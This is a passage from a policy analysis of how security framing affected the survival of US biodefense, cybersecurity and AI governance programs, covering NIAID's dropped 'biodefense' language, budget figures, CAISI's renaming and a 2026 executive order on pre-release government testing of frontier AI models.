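Both kinds of program had a security purpose and belonged to the same department, so neither factor explains the difference between them. One possible explanation is Patashnik's argument about beneficiaries. Vaccine makers may depend on a government contract, but hospitals receive only a small share of their income from preparedness grants. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* adds that health officials had less leverage to persuade hospital leaders to take part as the grants shrank. Smaller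 grants therefore give hospitals less reason to rely on the program, which leaves it with fewer committed defenders.

The hospital grants also moved away from their original purpose. States have used them for hurricanes, floods, heat waves and mass shootings, while BioShield remained limited to certified threats. This broader use probably made the grants more useful, but it also made them harder to defend as protection against attack. The countermeasure programs may have lasted better because they stayed closer to the national security label, because companies lobbied for them, or because vaccine stockpiles are easier to measure than hospital preparedness. The budget record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

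Hospitals also get more money after disasters, but the increase rarely lasts. In 2020 Congress provided more than $130 billion in one-time payments to hospitals and other health care providers in response to COVID-19. The hospital program's yearly grants afterwards stayed near their pre-pandemic level.

### Dropping the word "biodefense"

In February 2026 *Nature* reported that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had told its staff to remove the terms "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website. *Nature* had obtained emails with the instructions and spoken to four employees, who expected the institute to give these subjects and HIV lower priority, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

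NIH director Jay Bhattacharya and colleagues, including the institute's acting director, Jeffery Taubenberger, had given their reasons a month earlier in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote that the institute would concentrate on the infectious diseases that most affect Americans now, and would also support research on the immune system, allergies and autoimmune disease. This choice is defensible because people suffer from existing diseases every day, while an engineered pathogen may never appear. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's Center on Emerging Infectious Diseases, replied that ignoring such threats would only leave the country less prepared for them.

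Total funding for the institute has not fallen so far. The American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page* lists the institute's budget as $6.5 billion in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. Holohan's *Final and Steady* records that Trump signed the 2026 appropriation on 3 February, so Congress had settled that year's total before the *Nature* report appeared.

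Biodefense research could be cut even while the institute's total budget held steady. About a third of the budget, roughly $2.2 billion, supported work on dangerous pathogens, emerging diseases, and chemical and radiation threats. Congress leaves most choices of project to the institute, so its leaders can move that money without a new law. Because many grants run for several years, a change of priorities would show up mainly as fewer new awards. For 2027 the administration has requested $4.75 billion for the institute, a cut of 27 percent, compared with 12 percent for NIH as a whole. The larger cut suggests the institute's standing had fallen, but the request doesn't show whether biodefense was the reason.

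ASPR, in the same department, describes its mission as strengthening national security and used that mission to help justify its 2027 request. Officials under the same president and health secretary therefore treated the label as an asset at ASPR and as something to remove at the institute. Anthony Fauci ran the institute for nearly four decades, until 2022, and many Republicans blame him for the government's COVID-19 policies and for supporting risky virus research. His successors may have wanted to distance the institute from that history, but neither their published reasons nor the emails described in press reports establish whether they did.

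*US Biodefense Policy Under Scrutiny* (2026), an opinion article in Infection Control Today, points out an apparent contradiction. The administration promotes the theory that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, which seems a strong reason to invest in biodefense. Yet the federal advisory board on biosecurity had only 5 of its 25 voting seats filled and had not met since November 2024. Officials who believe laboratory research caused the pandemic may see biodefense research as part of the danger, just as CISA's critics came to see that agency as a threat to Americans' rights.

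### Total spending on biodefense

Total federal spending on biodefense is hard to track because no official body adds it up. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, pointed out that neither the White House budget office nor Congress tracked these programs as a whole. Outside groups have made their own counts, using different definitions.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $1.3 billion in funding for defense against biological weapons in fiscal year 2001, $5.0 billion in 2002 and $5.6 billion in 2003. Biodefense became a mostly civilian program as politicians began to present it as part of a war. The Defense Department's share of the funding fell from 55 percent in 2001 to 21 percent in 2002, even though its own spending rose, because the health department's funding grew ninefold.

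For 2017, Watson and Watson estimated federal health security spending at $12.9 billion, almost $800 million less than the year before. That total includes spending on nuclear and chemical threats and general disaster preparation, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures. Only about 13 percent of it, or $1.7 billion, went to programs aimed specifically at bioterrorism.

The trend in total biodefense funding since 2024 is less clear. The Council on Strategic Risks' *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), an online tool on federal biodefense spending, appeared more than a year before Trump returned to office. Feller reports that agencies with a role in biodefense had more than $20 billion in 2024, but NIH alone had $47 billion that year, so the figure cannot be their combined budgets. Published budgets for the large programs suggest that enacted funding held steady or rose slightly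 through 2026. BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile each gained between $20 million and $35 million that year, while the hospital grants and the institute's budget stayed level. These budgets exclude the military and most work abroad, where the near-closure of the Agency for International Development removed much of the US capacity to respond to outbreaks.

### The explanations each comparison favors

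The table sets the comparisons against the possible reasons for a program's survival.

| Comparison | Held constant | Result | Explanation it favors | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Director and OPPR | President, White House setting, security purpose | One had a confirmed leader while the other was empty | Political alignment, with some help from a stronger statute | Officials may find cyber threats more convincing |
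| CISA and Homeland Security | President, department, security purpose | CISA lost about a third of its staff; the department lost about 1% | Political alignment | Immigration hiring hides losses elsewhere |
| Military and civilian cyber | President, many of the same attackers | Requests for 2026 rose about 4% for the military and fell about 7% for civilian agencies | Protection for the Pentagon rather than for the label | The totals cover different work |
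| Countermeasures and preparedness grants | Health department, origin after 2001 | Countermeasure funding grew while grants shrank | Beneficiaries | Countermeasures also stayed closer to the security purpose |
| NIAID before and after it dropped "biodefense" | Institute, president | Total funding has not changed so far | None yet | Spending on biodefense may have changed within the total |

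## How AI measures have fared, and whether the precedents apply to them

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's general executive order on AI, but he left Biden's memorandum on AI and national security in force for more than sixteen months. The security label may have helped the memorandum last longer, but it did not protect a rule on chip exports that Biden had justified almost entirely on security grounds. The Trump administration withdrew that rule within four months of taking office.

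### The measures Trump inherited

| Measure | Main justification | Issued | Fate under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips for China | National security | October 2022, tightened later | Kept, with exceptions |
| Executive Order 14110 | Safety, civil rights and security together | October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Safety | November 2023 | Renamed in June 2025 and given a security mission |
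| Guidance on civilian agencies' use of AI | Safety and civil rights | March 2024 | Replaced in April 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | National security | October 2024 | Replaced 5 June 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | National security | January 2025 | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

Biden's 2023 AI order dealt with jobs, consumer protection and civil rights as well as security. Its strongest provision required companies training the largest models to report on that work and share the results of safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The law gave him the authority to act, but critics still saw the order as regulation rather than a defense measure, and Trump campaigned on repealing it.

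The 2024 memorandum set rules for how defense and intelligence agencies should adopt AI and which uses they should avoid. The fairest comparison is with the White House budget office's guidance for civilian agencies, since both documents governed the government's own use of AI. The civilian guidance lasted about ten weeks under Trump before the budget office replaced it. The memorandum lasted longer, which is the clearest sign in AI policy that a security purpose can delay a policy's replacement, though it may also have lasted because it drew less attention from critics.

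Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy." It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and aims to stop any supplier from disabling an AI system the military depends on. That provision followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

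Much of the earlier policy carried over into Trump's national security AI memo. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, found more continuity than change, particularly in keeping human commanders responsible for how the military uses AI. He was less sure that anyone would trust the Trump White House to carry out the policy. Similarly, research on executive orders found that presidents tend to amend foreign policy orders instead of revoking them.

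### Chip exports

Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in his last week in office. It divided countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy, partly to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries. Two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it argued would burden American firms and offend friendly governments.

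The administration promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's analysis, listed several forms the replacement might take, including stricter worldwide licensing, controls aimed at smuggling hubs and deals with individual countries. Deals came first, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The government also set up a program to promote AI exports. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the program should serve US economic strategy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

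Trump kept the main controls on China but repeatedly changed their limits. In April 2025 his administration required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. It reversed course in July, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue.

Both presidents described their chip policies as protecting national security. Biden's officials worried that chips sold abroad would strengthen China's military, while Trump's officials thought the country would be safer if the world built its AI on American technology. The law behind the controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no expiry date, so the power to restrict exports carries over from one administration to the next. But the law also gives the president wide discretion, so a president who sees the threat differently can remove any particular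 restriction.

### The testing center's new mission

The AI Safety Institute stayed open, but its justification changed. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The same statement told CAISI to test AI models for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and resist foreign regulation of American ones.

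Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission would continue and that this reflected bipartisan support. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. Both descriptions fit, because the government kept testing models for dangerous capabilities but dropped much of the broader idea of safety. It is impossible to know whether the institute would have closed under its old name.

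The new mission brought little money at first. Congress allocated $10 million to CAISI for fiscal year 2026, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026). That matched the ceiling Congress had set for the first year of CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the center's budget to about $15 million.

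The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory funding by 14 percent, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The president therefore proposed to protect AI testing while shrinking the agency around it, the reverse of what happened to CISA inside Homeland Security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told Congress in January that the center could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

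IFP, a think tank that supports faster scientific progress, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it, and $26 million for a minimal version. IFP compares the larger sum to the price of one F-35 fighter, but Congress would not be taking the money from fighters, because CAISI is funded through the appropriation for Commerce and science agencies.

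The center's leadership and public role deteriorated even as its proposed budget grew. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that the center's director, Chris Fall, was resigning after three months. In August a letter from Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, cited reports that the White House had forced out both Fall and Collin Burns, another head of the center. Senator Budd's office (2026) had sent a letter in June about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test results. Budd is a Republican, so lawmakers from both parties had raised concerns.

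By November the center had its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), described it as a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

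Security framing appears to have succeeded here. The center exists, the president wants to more than double its budget, and its mission matches the administration's interests. But a testing body that publishes nothing gives outsiders little evidence that it still does its job, and staff who answer to the White House may find it harder to report results the president dislikes. The center also still has no statute. Roll Call reported that a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would provide one and authorize funding. The bill will expire with this Congress in January unless both chambers pass it first.

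### The turn toward oversight in 2026

The administration became more interested in oversight after AI models became capable of hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting.

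Officials then drafted an order that would reportedly have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 90 days before release. Trump pulled it on 21 May because he worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Oversight had been justified on security grounds, but this competing security concern led the administration to cut the maximum review period by two-thirds, to 30 days.

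The final order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed on 2 June. It sets out this procedure:

1. Agencies design secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
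3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order describes the system as voluntary and states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. So part of the old policy returned once the threat became more convincing, though with a narrower justification and no duty to report.

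On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the restriction a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, and in practice the public lost access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the decision to an apparent report from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards. The article objected that the government had followed no formal testing process and had stretched a law written for another purpose. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

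OpenAI was more cautious with its next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a wide launch in July. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events turned a voluntary program into licensing in practice, because no company could ignore a request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, reaches much the same conclusion.

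Others read the June order as a sign that the administration wanted little regulation. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* called the approach laissez-faire. That term fits the order's text, but it poorly describes the government's actions, which included export controls ten days later.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August and kept it secret, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

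None of the 2026 measures has faced a change of president, and none will before January 2029 unless Trump leaves office early. A successor could abandon the framework without repealing a law or even publishing a notice, since the public has never seen it. Companies feel pressure because they believe this president might restrict their models, and a new president would have to create that belief again.

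### Who assesses the models

Security framing changed which agencies do the testing. Under Biden, AI companies shared models voluntarily with NIST, a civilian standards body. Under the June order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the classified tests, and the NSA's director makes the decisive judgment. The order mentions NIST only as an agency to consult and does not name CAISI.

The order also requires CISA to issue directives to protect civilian government networks, help local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals obtain AI tools for defense, and take part in a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software flaws. Treasury leads the clearinghouse, although finding and warning about such flaws had been one of CISA's central jobs.

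CISA received these duties after losing about a third of its staff. Axios reported that the agency had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and that it did not get access to Mythos when other agencies did. One industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game." *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the Homeland Security secretary said in June that the agency probably needed about 2,800 people, about 500 more than it had in March.

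The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in 2027, and that it was unclear who would pay for the wider services to states and local governments. CISA had taken on new responsibilities in response to an AI threat without regaining the capacity to perform them.

This fits Lewis's finding that agencies were more likely to end in wartime. Concern about a threat can strengthen a government function while weakening the body that used to perform it. The government did more testing of AI models in 2026, but CAISI was not its main tester.

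### AI and biological risk

The June order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, although AI companies have long ranked biological attacks among their worst fears. The 2023 order, since revoked, had called for stronger biological safeguards. As of August 2026, the replacement for Biden's policy on screening buyers of synthetic genetic material was still overdue.

Interest revived after the hacking scare. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks and was trying to give officials a version of its model for biological defense. At the Pentagon, a former leader of the first Trump administration's COVID-19 vaccine program was helping to use AI to develop defenses against future pandemics. CAISI's 2027 budget request, which predated the scare, also covered tests for chemical and biological threats.

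The government had meanwhile lost many of the people who would do this work. Reorganizations had emptied the White House offices and broken up biological threat units in Homeland Security and in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, concluded that the administration's funding proposals did not match its rhetoric on biosecurity. Referring to the staff losses, a former White House expert said officials had "kneecapped themselves" in making policy with "staying power." Without specialists to weigh how a rule would affect both attackers and legitimate researchers, officials are more likely to write one that the next administration has good reason to discard.

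A scientist who had worked for the first Trump administration and for Biden's told the paper that every change of administration disrupts continuity, but that this one had been especially disruptive for biosecurity. AI made the biological threat more urgent, but the specialists were gone before officials came to think so.

### Arguments over relying on security

In his half of the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, urges Congress to put the main parts of Trump's June memorandum into the annual defense and intelligence bills. These include the rules on autonomous weapons, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for staff and independent testing. He argues that writing them into law would turn a president's position into a "credible commitment." In this argument, the measures would last because they were in statute,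 and the security label would only help to get the statute passed.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order is a useful beginning that sets up the framework of a workable system but fails to make it mandatory. On this view, a security order could still matter after the president who signed it leaves office, because a later Congress could use the tests, procedures and experienced officials already in place. That depends on all three still being there, and the officials may leave even if the documents remain, as happened with OPPR's playbook.

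J. Benton Heath is less hopeful in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. He argues that the order works by giving the executive branch control over who may use a valuable technology, so that it can reward friends and punish enemies. The White House and a few companies would settle the rules through private bargaining, with no criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. Heath also points out that the 30 days come before release to those partners, and that the order does not specify how long the public might wait after that.

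Heath allows that the order may quietly come to nothing, like many of Trump's initiatives, or that it could last a long time if the leading companies come to value and defend a system that shuts out smaller rivals. The second outcome would fit Patashnik's theory of why policies endure, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted the system to control those companies.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries about measures that survive a change of administration. It argues that any choke point the government builds now, even with good intentions, will become a political tool for the administration that inherits it. It prefers a proposal from Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier in which companies would voluntarily let CAISI test models with new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law, but companies could stop taking part at any time.

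A related objection is that secrecy makes it hard to build the outside support that has kept other programs going. Vaccine makers could lobby for BARDA because they knew its budget and what it bought. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures taken separately, but criticizes what the order keeps from public view. There are good reasons to keep tests of hacking ability secret, since publishing them could help attackers.

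Conner and Nguyen disagree about the administration, but both want a statute, and neither expects a security justification to be enough on its own. Conner, one of the administration's sharpest critics, accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model and that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Nguyen regards the memorandum as a serious attempt to manage dependence on private companies.

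### Which precedents fit

AI measures come in several forms, and each resembles a different part of the cyber and biodefense record.

| Form | Current example | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | CAISI | CISA | CAISI has no statute |
| Purchasing fund | Proposed secure computing centers and AI test range | BioShield and BARDA | AI companies have many other customers |
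| White House office | Task Force for Super Intelligence | NSC pandemic directorate | New AI models keep attention on the threat |
| Rule on companies | Controls on chips and AI models | Chemical plant security standards | Export control law does not expire |

The analogy works best for CAISI, the testing body. Like CISA, it needs scarce specialists, depends on yearly appropriations and suffers when the president or his staff distrust it. CAISI may find it even harder to replace people, because it competes with AI companies for them. In its cost estimate, IFP assumes salaries of about $195,000 for technical staff, close to the top of the normal federal scale, and says senior researchers would have to earn more than that scale allows. CISA's statute did not keep it from losing staff, so Obernolte's bill would do more to protect CAISI from being abolished than to protect its workforce.

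CAISI does have one advantage, which is that it has organized beneficiaries. Developers want a single point of contact in the government, and Anthropic and OpenAI have shared models for testing since 2024. But their support could waver, because a company that likes having a tester reassure its customers may turn against it when it finds something wrong.

The precedent of the White House health security offices also applies closely to AI. A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* addresses Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair of a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. The letter came from a Democrat and a Republican, which shows interest in both parties, but the pandemic directorate had that too. Unless Congress establishes the task force by law, the next president can dissolve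 it as easily as earlier presidents closed the health security offices.

No AI program yet resembles BioShield, under which the government promised to buy products that had no other market. Trump's memorandum calls for secure computing centers and a range for testing military AI, but only if Congress provides the money. Once built, they would be hard to undo, like a stockpile the government had already bought. The contracts to run AI models on them would be much easier to undo. The memorandum directs agencies to use several suppliers and drop those that break its policies, and the health secretary's cancellation of mRNA contracts showed how quickly an official can change what a security program buys.

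The government also has less power over AI companies than over vaccine makers. Nguyen observes that the government is among the largest customers for a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. Anthropic, unlike a maker of anthrax vaccine, could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep selling to businesses. AI companies therefore have less reason than BioShield's suppliers to lobby for a government purchasing program.

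The precedents are weakest for rules on companies, because almost all the programs that lasted well gave companies money or free services. The nearest match is the chemical security program, whose authority Congress let lapse in 2023. Export control law is permanent, so it avoids that danger. But a rule can end while the law behind it remains, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. AI companies also have far more money than most regulated industries to spend on lobbying against a rule or challenging it in court.

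A court challenge to rules on open-weight models is a serious possibility. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the government little room to regulate models that anyone can download. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a developer might argue that export law does not cover releasing a model to Americans. A developer might also argue that software is protected speech. A purchasing program faces no such risk, because a company that dislikes a contract can decline it.

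Some in the industry, however, favor regulation. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the administration's vetting plans had left some in the industry wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Companies may prefer a predictable law to a president who can withdraw their product overnight. If so, a statutory rule would have defenders on a scale that the chemical program's rules never had, but those companies would also get to shape it.

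The fast pace of AI development could help or hurt these measures. Attention to biodefense faded between outbreaks, but AI may not have such long quiet periods because powerful new models now arrive every few months. However, the budget process is too slow to keep up. The administration prepared its 2027 request for CAISI before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the first regular budget that officials could plan with the model's abilities in mind is for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.
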